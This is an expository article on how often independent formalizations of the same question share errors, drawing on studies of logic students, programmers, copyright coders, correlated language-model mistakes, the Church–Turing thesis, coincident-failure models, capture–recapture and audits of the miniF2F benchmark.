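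Greenman and colleagues counted kinds of mistake rather than identical formulas, so their study has no equivalent of the 758 matching answers about cubes, but one mistake is specific enough to compare. The sentence to be translated says that the red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. The translation "eventually, red is on and, from the next state onward, always off" is tempting but too weak. It doesn't restrict what happens before that state, so it also accepts a light that comes on, goes off, comes on again and then stays off.

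Twelve of the 57 students in the first group mistakenly assumed that "eventually" refers to the first time something happens. So did three of the 11 students in the last group and two formal methods researchers, although the researchers made fewer mistakes overall than the students. Greenman and colleagues also found this mistake in a published robotics paper. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, extended the surveys to a version of the logic for runs that end, and experts again made mistakes.

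The most common kind of error in all three groups was mishandling "always", usually by leaving it out. Every question in the study had at least one answer with this omission. For example, a formula for "Whenever the red light is on, it is off in the next state" restricts only the first two states if it lacks "always". If the light is off in the first state, it can then come on and stay on forever without violating the formula.

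English may encourage this mistake, because speakers often omit "always". "The shop opens at nine" normally describes every working day, but a word-for-word translation would describe a single opening. Two authors who translate such a sentence literally will produce equivalent formulas that are both too weak.

People made fewer mistakes when explaining a formula in English than when writing one. The students got 23% and 24% of the explanations wrong, and the researchers 15%. The two tasks used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that reading someone else's formula is easier than writing one, and that a person who cannot write formulas reliably may still be useful as a reviewer.

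### Programmers encoding a speed limit

Programmers can formalize even a seemingly clear rule like a speed limit in very different ways. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers to write software that would issue speeding tickets. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the programmers worked independently and all had exact figures for the car's speed and the limit, but their programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit.

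This can easily happen. Suppose a sensor takes one reading per second, and a car is slightly over the limit for 90 seconds, under it for 5, and over it again for 60.

| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading over the limit | 150 |
| One for each unbroken period over the limit | 2 |
| One for the whole journey | 1 |
| None unless the driver exceeds the limit by a clear margin | 0 |

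All four programs agree on when the car was speeding. They disagree on what counts as one offense and how much speeding to tolerate, which a police officer would normally decide on the spot. On the real journey, hills pushed the car over the limit even with cruise control set exactly to it, so the choice of tolerance mattered.

According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the researchers attributed the spread to assumptions and legal interpretation, such as whether to enforce the letter of the law or its intent. By that explanation, most of the spread came from gaps in the rule. But the programmers had no legal training, and a court might reject some of their readings. Without a legal ruling on each choice, nobody can say exactly how much of the spread came from ambiguity and how much from error.

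A spread like this is a good result for a cross-check because it shows which decisions the text leaves open. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and she wanted a secret exemption for herself. The programmers evidently disliked something their programs had in common, and comparing ticket counts would not have shown what it was.

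### Lawyers encoding copyright law

Although the three coders in the Australian copyright experiment had legal training and had agreed on key terms, their versions still differed widely. Witt and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty to grammatically ambiguous sentences, and some to provisions whose meaning depends on other parts of the Act or on other texts. A summary of the project in Research Features gives similar reasons.

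Links between provisions can lead to a different kind of mistake from an ambiguous sentence. Suppose one section of an Act permits copying by "a library", and a definition elsewhere restricts the word to libraries open to the public. A coder who misses the definition makes an error, even though the broader reading is reasonable from the section alone. If all the coders miss it, they will agree on a rule that is too broad. The brief should therefore include every provision that affects the meaning, or coders should at least record where they looked.

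Part of the spread came from the level of detail, because two coders can understand the law in the same way and choose different levels without either making an error. Brunello and colleagues warn that comparing formulas directly mixes up disagreement about what the text means with disagreement about how to represent it. They translate "Every student passed some exam" in three ways, one of which introduces grades and represents passing an exam as getting a sufficient grade in it. All three can be correct, but only the version with grades can record what grade a student got.

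The copyright experiment can't measure the coders' error, because a statute has no official formal version to compare their work with. To separate the causes of their differences, a lawyer would have to check whether each one changes the outcome of any case and, if so, decide whether the Act allows both outcomes.

### Language models that get the same questions wrong

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that counts identical mistakes in formalizations by different companies' models. Researchers have measured how often repeated samples from one model disagree, and how often coding agents' programs fail together. The best available evidence on different models formalizing the same text is indirect and comes from multiple-choice tests.

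Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

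Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They point out that simple agreement is a misleading measure of similarity, because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

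Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than their accuracy predicts, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues use a fuller version that also accounts for the probability each model gives each option. They found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

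Some of these shared errors have an innocent explanation. The official answers to a test are sometimes wrong, and two models that both answer such a question correctly are then counted as making the same mistake. These cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors of better models. Strong models also get only the hard questions wrong, and hard questions often include one especially tempting wrong answer. A cross-check would still miss a mistake that models share because they chose the same tempting answer.

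The 60% figure can't be carried over to formalizations. A test offers only a few wrong answers, usually ones its author expects people to choose, while someone formalizing a sentence can go wrong in many more ways, so identical mistakes should be rarer. But the students' translations show that a single misreading can account for most of the wrong formulas even without options to choose from. Both studies also used models that are now well out of date. Although current models make fewer mistakes, they may share a larger proportion of them if similarity has continued to rise with ability.

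#### Models as judges of formalizations

A study of identical mistakes would need a reliable way to tell which formalizations are wrong, and language models have not always provided one. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2025) reexamined the best published model at the time for formalizing mathematics. Its developers had used language models as judges and reported an accuracy of 97%, but when an expert in Lean checked the output, the accuracy was 67%. So at least three in ten of the formalizations that the judges accepted must have been wrong.

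This doesn't show that the judges shared the formalizer's misreadings, since they may have been bad at reading Lean. Newer judges have also done much better, as in the audits by Zhang and colleagues.

A judge can also miss a mistake because the method hides it. In the example of inserting an element into a list, one candidate formula causes an error when the element is "null". Liu and colleagues had a model describe each candidate in English, then had a model compare the description with the original sentence. The description included only the requirement that the element at that position "equals the inserted element", as in the original, so the judge gave the faulty candidate a perfect score. Running the formula on test cases exposed the problem because the tests included "null", which neither sentence mentioned.

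The method used for the logic students would work well for models. Researchers could give models from several companies the same texts and vocabulary, use a theorem prover to compare each result with an expert's formalization, and group equivalent wrong results together. The group sizes would show how often two models make the same mistake. An expert would also have to mark which wrong results fit another reasonable reading of the text, as Greenman and colleagues did.

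### When definitions of "computable" agreed

The best-known case of agreement between formalizations comes from the 1930s, when several mathematicians tried to define what it means for a function to be computable. The intended question was roughly which functions a person could calculate by following fixed rules, given unlimited time and paper. Their definitions look very different:

- **Lambda-definability**, due to Alonzo Church, represents numbers and functions as expressions and calculates by substituting one expression into another.
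- **General recursiveness**, which Kurt Gödel developed from a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, defines a function by equations from which one can derive each of its values.
- **Turing machines**, due to Alan Turing, read and write symbols one at a time on a tape according to a finite table of instructions.

Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the first two definitions define the same functions. Turing then proved that his machines compute exactly the functions that Church's definition covers. Such proofs show how one system can imitate another. For example, to show that a Turing machine can compute every lambda-definable function, one describes a machine that carries out the substitutions step by step.

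The claim that these definitions capture the intended notion is now called the Church–Turing thesis. Church regarded the equivalence of two such different definitions as evidence for the thesis, and Kleene later listed this equivalence among the reasons to believe it. Many textbooks still give this argument.

The definitions were only partly separate. Church and Kleene both worked at Princeton, where Gödel lectured on general recursiveness in 1934. Turing developed his machines in Cambridge before he knew of Church's work. Emil Post, in New York, published a very similar model in 1936 without knowing of Turing's. But they had all learned logic from much the same literature.

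#### Kreisel's objection

The logician Georg Kreisel (1965), in his survey *Mathematical Logic*, denied that the equivalence of the definitions supports the thesis, because it does not rule out a systematic error. The definitions might all leave out the same computable functions and still be provably equivalent.

Kreisel compared this with the claim that the standard axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove every provable fact about whole numbers. Gödel had shown that claim to be false. The statement that the axioms never lead to a contradiction can be expressed as a claim about whole numbers, and mathematicians can prove it with stronger principles, but not from the axioms themselves. The claim had seemed to have overwhelming support because practically every fact about whole numbers that mathematicians had proved in ordinary work could also be proved from the axioms, but none of those facts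 was of the kind that could reveal the gap.

Equivalent definitions of "computable" can share an error, such as covering too narrow a class of functions. Suppose one author defines the computable functions as the *primitive recursive* ones, which are built from very simple functions, such as adding 1, by combining them and by defining each value from the one before. A second author allows any program in which the number of times each loop will repeat is fixed before the loop starts. Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie proved in the 1960s that these definitions are equivalent, although they look quite different.

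Both definitions are too narrow. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann published a function that anyone with enough patience can calculate by following simple rules, but that grows too fast to be primitive recursive. Comparing the two definitions would not reveal the mistake, because they agree. The two authors would discover it only by testing a case from outside the definitions, such as Ackermann's function, or by asking what following a rule involves.

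#### Turing's answer

Turing asked that question directly. His paper of 1936, *On Computable Numbers*, starts from a person calculating on squared paper and asks what such a person can do in a single step. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The person uses a finite number of different symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart.
2. The person can take in only a limited number of symbols at once. Nobody can tell at a glance whether two very long rows of nines are the same length, so they have to compare them piece by piece.
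3. The person's relevant states of mind are also finite in number, for a similar reason. Someone who takes a break can replace a state of mind with a written note about how to continue.
4. In one basic step, the person changes a single symbol or shifts attention by a limited distance.
5. The current state of mind and the symbols in view determine the next step.

A machine with a finite table of instructions can imitate each such step, so it can carry out the whole calculation. Conversely, a person with enough time and paper can follow any machine's table.

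This answers Kreisel's objection because it connects one definition to the intended question without relying on agreement among definitions. If the five premises are true of a person who follows fixed rules, the definition includes every function that such a person can calculate. Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, argued in 1988 that Turing had in effect proved a theorem. Kreisel did not reject the thesis, and thought that its real support came from the analysis of machine-like behavior. Gödel was not persuaded by the proof that his own definition was equivalent to Church's, and accepted the thesis only after he had read Turing.

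Gödel later questioned the argument's third premise. He suggested that the mind develops as it learns, so the number of its distinct states might grow without limit. This is a serious point about what mathematicians can discover, but it doesn't refute an analysis of people who follow rules fixed in advance. The premises also don't cover every physical machine, since a machine may change many symbols at the same time. Gandy analyzed mechanical devices separately in 1980. Whether Turing's definition is right therefore depends on whether the questioner means computable by a person following rules, by a mind or by a machine.

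The equivalence proofs still have some value. If Turing had made a slip that left his machines unable to carry out some ordinary calculation, trying to match them to Church's definition would probably have exposed it. The proofs also let a careful analysis of one definition justify every equivalent one. Turing's argument, for example, also supports Church's definition, which is much harder to connect directly with a person calculating by hand.

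Few questions in an ordinary cross-check will get an analysis as thorough as Turing's, but the organizer can do something simpler by splitting one formalization into separate claims and asking the questioner about each. For Goldbach's conjecture, the claims might be that the even numbers start at 4, that the same prime may appear twice and that 1 is not a prime.

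## Estimating what agreement leaves undetected

The chance that two agreeing versions share an error depends on how often each author goes wrong and on whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated in a few difficult places. Simple algebra shows how much this concentration matters.

### Why separate authors go wrong together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for programs. They imagine everyone who could have been asked to write a given program, and let t(x) be the share whose programs would fail on input x. t(x) is near 0 for easy inputs and may be above 0.5 for hard ones.

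1. Pick two programmers at random. Because they work separately, the chance that both programs fail on x is t(x) times t(x), or t(x)².
2. Now pick the input at random too. The chance that both programs fail is the average of t(x)² over all inputs.
3. The variance of t measures how much t differs from one input to another. It equals the average of t² minus the square of the average of t.

Rearranging step 3 gives the result:

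chance that both fail = (average of t)² + variance of t

The first term is what statistical independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Separately written programs will therefore almost always fail together more often than independence predicts, even if nobody broke the organizer's rules.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, not 0.25.

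The gap is small because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example with a much larger one. The program has only five possible inputs:

| Input | How often it occurs | t, the share of programmers who get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 |

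A single program fails 0.58% of the time on average. Two programs fail together 0.37% of the time, but if failures were independent, the rate would be 0.0034%. Most failures come from inputs 3 and 4, which more than half of the programmers get wrong, so a second program helps little there. One program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes it more likely that the other has failed too.

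### Authors who find different things hard

The result changes if the two authors work in different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, give each method its own t. If one author uses method A and the other uses method B, the chance that both fail is:

(average of t for A) × (average of t for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. With a negative covariance, the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

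Bishop describes this happening with some pairs of faults in the reactor programs from England, Norway and Finland. In each pair, both faults affected a result that could only be 0 or 1. One fault always produced a 1 when it had any effect, and the other always produced a 0, so the two programs were never both wrong at once.

Authors' habits could have the same effect on formalizations. Suppose one author always takes "between 33 and 40" to include the endpoints, another always takes it to exclude them, and questioners mean each about half the time. Each author is wrong about half the time, but they are never wrong together. Comparing their versions reveals every such error, but because the versions differ on every range, somebody has to ask the questioner about each one.

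Negative covariance is not guaranteed. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment with planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call "rather a contrived" case. But a positive covariance is still an improvement if it is smaller than the variance it replaces, as one would expect when two equally reliable methods have different weaknesses. Equal reliability matters because a very different author who makes many more mistakes may share more errors with the first author than a similar but more careful one would.

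### The 1986 programs, pair by pair

Knight and Leveson's published counts are detailed enough to calculate what a second program was worth in their experiment:

1. The 27 programs failed 18,962 times in total, an average of 702 failures per program in a million tests.
2. If k programs fail on the same test, they form k(k − 1)/2 pairs that fail together. Added up over the 1,255 coincident failures, this gives 4,550.
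3. The 27 programs form 351 pairs, so the average pair failed together on 4,550/351 tests, or about 13 in a million.
4. Under independence, the rate for each pair would be the product of its two failure rates. The average of these products is 0.36 in a million.

An average pair of programs therefore failed together about 54 times less often than a single program failed. If failures were independent, the factor would be about 1,900. In other words, when one program had failed a test, another picked at random also failed it about 1.8% of the time, compared with its usual failure rate of 0.07%. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, nearly all of the 13 joint failures come from the variance.

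The number of joint failures varied widely between pairs. Of the 162 pairs with one program from each university, 126 never failed together. The other 36 pairs had 1,773 joint failures, 648 of them in two pairs that shared a program from Irvine. An organizer with only two programs could not have known whether theirs was one of the many pairs that did much better than average or one of the few that did much worse.

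The same counts allow a rough test of whether different backgrounds help. Pairs of programs from different universities failed together 10.9 times in a million on average, and pairs from the same university 14.7 times. The difference is in the hoped-for direction, but a few unusual programs could easily account for it.

### From joint failures to identical misreadings

These figures concern one input at a time. An equivalence check covers all inputs, so two faulty versions pass it only if they are wrong in exactly the same way. The relevant figure for formalizations is therefore how often two authors produce equivalent wrong versions.

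In the 1986 data, the 21 programs that failed at least once all had different failure counts, from 2 to 9,656, so no two of them failed on exactly the same tests. This includes the two programs that mishandled points on a line. Comparing any two of the 27 programs on all million tests would have revealed a disagreement unless both were among the six that never failed.

In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 121 pairs of faulty programs written by coding agents failed on exactly the same tests, and another 351 pairs consisted of two programs that never failed. If the programs in each faulty pair also gave the same wrong outputs, 472 pairs would have agreed on every test, including 121 (26%) in which both programs were wrong.

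A single program in that experiment had a 44% chance of being faulty (21 of 48). Complete agreement on a million tests would have lowered this only to 26%. For the students' programs, complete agreement would have lowered the chance from 78% (21 of 27) to zero, although only 15 pairs agreed completely.

The agents' result is probably the better guide to formalizations, because the students' programs differed in their algorithms and formalizations leave little room for such differences.

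How often two authors make the same misreading depends on how common each misreading is. If a share q of authors makes a particular misreading, two independent authors will both make it with probability q². If 10% of authors make it, both will do so 1% of the time. If that 10% were instead split evenly among ten different misreadings, two authors would make the same one only 0.1% of the time.

Finding one disagreement also doesn't guarantee finding every error. Two authors might both count 1 as a prime and differ about where the even numbers in Goldbach's conjecture start. Once they agree on where to start, their versions may be equivalent and still contain the error about 1.

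### What two agreeing versions are worth

Suppose two authors formalize the same 1,000 questions, and each misreads 100 of them. On the 100 questions the first author misreads, the second makes the same error on 30, makes a different error on 5, and is right on 65. The second author's other 65 errors are on questions the first gets right, which leaves 835 questions that both get right.

For comparison, if the errors are statistically independent, both authors are wrong on 10 questions in 1,000. If their errors are identical in one in five of these cases, that leaves 2 questions on which they make the same error.

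| Out of 1,000 questions | Errors often repeat | Errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 835 | 810 |
| Same error | 30 | 2 |
| Different errors | 5 | 8 |
| One right, one wrong | 130 | 180 |

In the first case the versions agree on 865 questions and are wrong on 30 of these, so an agreed answer has a 3.5% chance of being wrong. In the second case they agree on 812 and are wrong on 2, so the chance is 0.25%. The authors are equally careful in both cases, but an agreed answer is about 14 times less likely to be wrong in the second.

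A rough shortcut is to multiply an author's error rate by the *repeat rate*, the chance that the second author makes the same error as the first. Here that gives 10% × 30% = 3%, a little below the exact figure. Careful authors also help, provided their remaining errors are not mostly the popular ones. With an error rate of 2% and the same repeat rate, the estimate falls to about 0.6%.

A few misleading questions are enough to produce a repeat rate of 30%, even among authors who have never spoken to each other. Suppose 90 questions in 100 are clear, and authors misread each of them 5% of the time, in various ways. The other ten each contain a misleading phrase that causes 55% of authors to make the same mistake. The overall error rate is still 10%, but the repeat rate is about 31%.

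Measured rates of shared errors vary. When one of the coding agents' programs was faulty, another program picked at random had exactly the same failures about 25% of the time. When a logic student mistakenly added the converse to "only if", another student picked at random had made the same mistake about 7% of the time.

The number of disagreements is informative too. In the table, the authors disagree on 135 questions when errors often repeat and on 188 when they are independent. If an audit has established how often authors go wrong, unusually few disagreements are a warning sign, because every shared error removes two disagreements that separate errors would have caused. The rate of shared errors is:

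error rate − ½ × (disagreement rate + rate of different errors on the same question)

In the example this gives 10% − ½ × (13.5% + 0.5%) = 3%. But the estimate is sensitive to mistakes in the audit. If the auditor had put the error rate at 9%, the result would be 2%.

### Adding a third version

A third author drawn from the same group will repeat an error the first two shared at least as often as the second repeated the first's errors. This follows from the same reasoning as Eckhardt and Lee's result. If two authors made the same mistake, the question is probably misleading in some way, and the third author reads the same question.

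After two authors agree, 835 right versions and 30 wrong ones remain. Suppose the third author goes wrong on about 5% of the questions that the other two got right, which leaves about 793. The chance of error when all three agree then depends on how many of the 30 shared errors the third author repeats:

| Share of the 30 errors repeated | Wrong versions left | Chance of error when all three agree |
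|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 1.1% |
| 55% | 16.5 | 2.0% |
| 100% | 30 | 3.6% |

The first row is the best case, which requires every misleading question to be equally misleading. The second row matches the example in which ten questions in 100 mislead 55% of authors. In the last row, the question misleads everyone, so further versions from the same group are useless. If errors were independent, a third version would lower the chance of error from 0.25% to about 0.005%.

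Extra versions can help a cross-check even when they make a vote less reliable. Eckhardt and Lee consider a set of inputs on which 60% of programs fail. A vote among three programs is wrong on these inputs about 65% of the time, and adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely. A cross-check raises an alarm if even one program is right and the others are wrong, so it can miss the error only when every program fails. This happens 22% of the time with three programs and 8% with five.

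A third author of a different kind can do better than the best case in the table, because the misleading phrase may not mislead them. Littlewood and Miller proved a related result for systems that fail only if every version fails. They showed that it is best to spread the versions as evenly as possible across the available methods when there is no reason to prefer any of them. With five versions and three methods, for example, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. A cross-check resembles such a system, since an error goes undetected only if every version contains it. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the result doesn't hold for majority votes, where mixing methods can make things worse.

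### Planting ambiguities and errors

The repeat rate depends on the authors and the kind of question, so an organizer who wants a reliable estimate has to measure it. Finding no shared errors so far is not enough. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, illustrate the problem using two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If both fail together once in ten million hours, that is about a thousand times more often than independence predicts, yet someone who ran them for a hundred years would most likely never see a joint failure.

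Formalizers make far more errors than that, so a trial is feasible:

1. The organizer collects questions whose correct formalizations are already known, ideally including some that people have misread in the past.
2. Someone plants a known difficulty in some of them, such as a condition introduced by "only if" or a range that doesn't say whether the endpoints count.
3. The authors formalize these questions under the usual rules, mixed in with real ones so that they don't take special care.
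4. The organizer compares each result with the correct formalization, groups equivalent wrong versions, and counts how often two authors are in the same group.

If a planted ambiguity has two legitimate readings, neither is an error, so the organizer should record whether the authors choose different readings. If they all choose the same one, a cross-check will not reveal ambiguities of that kind. The organizer can also plant an error in the shared vocabulary, for example by listing 1 as a prime, to find out whether any author reports it.

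A small trial gives only a rough answer. Suppose the first author misreads eight questions out of 40 and the second repeats three of those errors. The observed repeat rate is 38%, but the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%. Even if the second author repeated none of the eight errors, that could be luck, since it would happen about 6% of the time with a true repeat rate of 30%. Using more authors on each question helps, because five authors form ten pairs. But all ten pairs read the same misleading phrases, so adding questions helps more.

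Planted errors can also measure how well reviewers find faults in the question before anyone formalizes it. In *N-fold inspection*, several separate teams look for faults in the same document, usually a list of software requirements. Martin and Tsai tried this in a pilot study and judged it cost-effective (*N-Fold Inspection*). Schneider, Martin and Tsai then gave nine teams a document with a known number of planted faults (*An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, 1992). The detection rate was low, and using several teams helped. Performance varied between teams, and some classes of fault were harder to find than others, so two teams will tend to miss the same faults.

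Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, measured this effect. Students looked for faults in two simulated railway signaling programs, each with eight planted faults. The researchers had taken the faults from real ones found at signaling contractors. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 tested the programs. On average, a reader missed 42.6% of the faults and a tester 48.3%. From the rates for each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults two people would both miss. The last column shows the product of the two average rates:

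| Who searches | Faults that both miss | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two testers | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One reader and one tester | 18.9% | 20.6% |

Two people using the same method missed more faults than they would have if their misses were independent, as Eckhardt and Lee's formula implies. A reader and a tester missed fewer, because faults that were harder for one method tended to be easier for the other, giving a negative covariance. For example, one fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers, while another escaped 28% of the testers and 81% of the readers. The negative covariance came entirely from one of the two programs. In the other program the covariance was slightly positive, but a reader and a tester still did better than two readers or two testers.

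The organizer can plant only the kinds of error that somebody has already thought of. Taking errors from past projects, as these researchers did, reduces this weakness but doesn't eliminate it.

### Estimating how many faults nobody found

*Capture–recapture* estimates the number of undetected faults without planting any. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

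Two reviewers of a brief can do the same with ambiguities. Suppose one finds 12, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's ambiguities, so probably found about half of all of them, which puts the total at about 20. Together the reviewers found 16, so about 4 remain. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap.

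This assumes that every ambiguity is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 10 ambiguities are obvious, and each reviewer finds each of them 90% of the time, while 10 are subtle, and each reviewer finds each of them 10% of the time. Each reviewer finds about 10, and about 8.2 are on both lists. The estimated total is 10 × 10/8.2, or about 12. Since the reviewers have found nearly 12 between them, they will conclude that almost nothing is left, when about 8 ambiguities remain.

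The cause is again the variance. If d is the chance that a reviewer finds a given fault, the estimate comes out at roughly the true number multiplied by:

(average of d)² / ((average of d)² + variance of d)

This fraction is below 1 unless all faults are equally easy to find. The signaling experiment shows how large the error can be with real people, because its 16 planted faults provide the true total. Applying the method to the average detection rates gives these results:

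| Who searches | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated to remain | Really remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 12.1 | 13.4 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Two testers | 11.1 | 12.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| One reader and one tester | 13.0 | 17.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

When two people use the same method, the estimate of undetected faults is about a third of the true number. With a reader and a tester, it is slightly too high, which is the safer mistake. Capture–recapture is therefore best suited to reviewers who work in different ways, and its result for similar reviewers is best treated as a minimum. No version of capture–recapture can count a fault that every reviewer is certain to miss.

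### Another version or more known answers?

An organizer with some time left could commission another version or ask the questioner for more examples with known answers. For such choices, Littlewood and colleagues prove that if two rounds of one method are as effective as two rounds of another, and the methods have different strengths, then one round of each is better than two rounds of either.

An invented example shows why. Suppose 100 shared errors remain after two authors have agreed. Half of them come from a misleading phrase, and the other half concern small or extreme cases. Another author catches 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second. A list of examples does the reverse. Either method alone removes 50 errors in its first round, but the second round differs:

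- Two more authors leave 2 errors of the first kind and 32 of the second, 34 in total.
- Two lists of examples also leave 34.
- One author and one list leave 8 of each kind, 16 in total.

Real methods will overlap more than this, and one of them may need far fewer resources or be much more effective. In that case the theorem doesn't apply, and using the better method twice can be the right choice.

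The planted questions can help compare adding another author with asking the questioner for examples. The organizer already knows how often another author repeats a shared error. To measure the examples, the organizer asks the questioner to write a list of them for each planted question and counts how many of the shared wrong versions the list rules out. Suppose a third author would catch 45% of shared errors after half a day's work, while ten examples catch 40% and take the questioner fifteen minutes. The examples should then come first. Afterward, the organizer should repeat the count using only the errors that the examples missed, because a second list may catch hardly any of them. At that point another version is probably the better use of time, especially from an author who works differently from the first two.

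## Using several versions when an AI system supplies the proof

An organizer who has several versions of a question can give them to an AI system in three ways:

1. Prove the versions equivalent, then ask the system to prove or refute one of them.
2. Ask the system to prove or refute every version.
3. Keep a strong version and a weak one, and ask the system to prove or refute each.

The third way is for a question whose exact meaning is still in doubt, perhaps because the questioner isn't available. It uses one version that implies the intended claim and another that the claim implies, as Acar and Goldweber do when they choose a formula.

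### When a "yes" or a "no" is safe

Call the intended claim I, the strong version S and the weak version W. S implies I, and I implies W. Then:

- If the system proves S, the answer is yes, because I follows from S.
- If the system refutes W, the answer is no, because W would be true if I were.
- If the system refutes S and proves W, the answer depends on what the questioner meant.

Suppose someone asks whether every even number between 6 and 12 is the sum of two different primes. "Between" may or may not include 6 and 12 themselves. The strong version includes both endpoints and the weak version includes neither. The table shows the result for this range and two others:

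| Range | Strong version covers | Weak version covers | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 | 8, 10, 12 | 10 | Strong version true: 3 + 5, 3 + 7, 5 + 7 | Yes |
| 4 to 10 | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6, 8 | Weak version false: 6 is only 3 + 3 | No |
| 6 to 12 | 6, 8, 10, 12 | 8, 10 | Strong version false at 6, weak version true | Open |

In the last row, the questioner only has to decide whether 6 counts. The rule also covers readings that nobody wrote down, such as one that includes the lower endpoint but not the upper, because they lie between S and W.

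A careless reader could mistake a result about a variant of Goldbach's conjecture for a result about the conjecture itself. The number 4 refutes version D, which asks for two odd primes, but this doesn't refute the conjecture because D is stronger. A counterexample to OpenAI's weaker theorem about numbers with an odd number of prime factors would have refuted the conjecture, but the theorem's proof doesn't settle it.

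I is not a formal statement, so no program can check that S implies it. The organizer can instead check that S implies every version and that every version implies W. A "yes" or "no" is then right if at least one version is right. If no version is strong enough to serve as S, the organizer can make S by joining all the versions with "and", and make W by joining them with "or".

### What each way costs

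Proving each version separately establishes the same thing as proving the "and" statement, and so does proving one version after showing that they are all equivalent. All three methods therefore show that the answer is right if at least one version states the question correctly. They differ in how much work they take and how they fail.

With five versions, the first way requires four equivalence proofs, each in two directions, and one proof of the answer. For a research problem, the equivalence proofs will usually be much easier than the proof of the answer. The risk is that nobody finds one of the equivalence proofs, even though the versions are equivalent. If the organizer obtains these proofs before anyone knows the answer, they are also evidence that the authors read the question the same way.

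The second way needs no separate equivalence check, but it can take up to five times as much proving. The system can often reuse its first proof. For example, once it has proved version A of Goldbach's conjecture, it can prove version B in a few more lines. If the system proves some versions and refutes others, the versions differ, and a refutation often supplies an example that shows where. However, one bad version is enough to prevent a "yes". A system given the five Goldbach versions would refute C and D almost at once and might never settle the other three.

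The third way leaves only two statements to settle, but S may be much harder to prove than the intended claim. If the gap between S and W is wide, this method will probably give no answer.

Some questions ask for a value instead of a "yes" or "no". *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of formal statements that Google DeepMind maintains. For these questions, the collection's contributors leave a blank for the answer and fix in advance what type of number belongs there. Otherwise, a system asked for 1/2 × 2 could answer 1, using fractions, or 0, using natural numbers, where Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0. A person still has to read the answer, since Lean can't check whether it is informative. Asked for the smallest number with some property, a system might define its answer as "the smallest number with this property".

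None of the three ways protects against an error that all the versions share. Suppose the shared vocabulary includes 1 among the primes, and the question is about the even numbers between 4 and 10. Then 4 = 1 + 3 and 6 = 1 + 5, so the system proves the strong version and the organizer reports a "yes", although the right answer is "no" under either reading of "between".

### How often published statements are wrong

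Researchers test AI provers on benchmarks, which are collections of formal statements to prove. A benchmark normally has one formal statement per problem, so audits of benchmarks show how often a single version is wrong.

The most thoroughly audited problem set is miniF2F, which came out in 2021 and has 488 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. It still had errors in 2025, when Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh found in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* that the formal and English statements differed for more than half of the problems. They corrected over 300 of the Lean statements. Sixteen had been impossible to prove, and another 169 were simpler than the original problems, 81 of them "excessively" so. The simpler statements typically left out part of the problem, added a helpful assumption, or covered only nonnegative numbers when the problem was about all real numbers.

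The excessively simplified statements made provers look better than they were. Of 36 such problems, the prover Goedel-V2 solved 31 as published but only 19 after correction.

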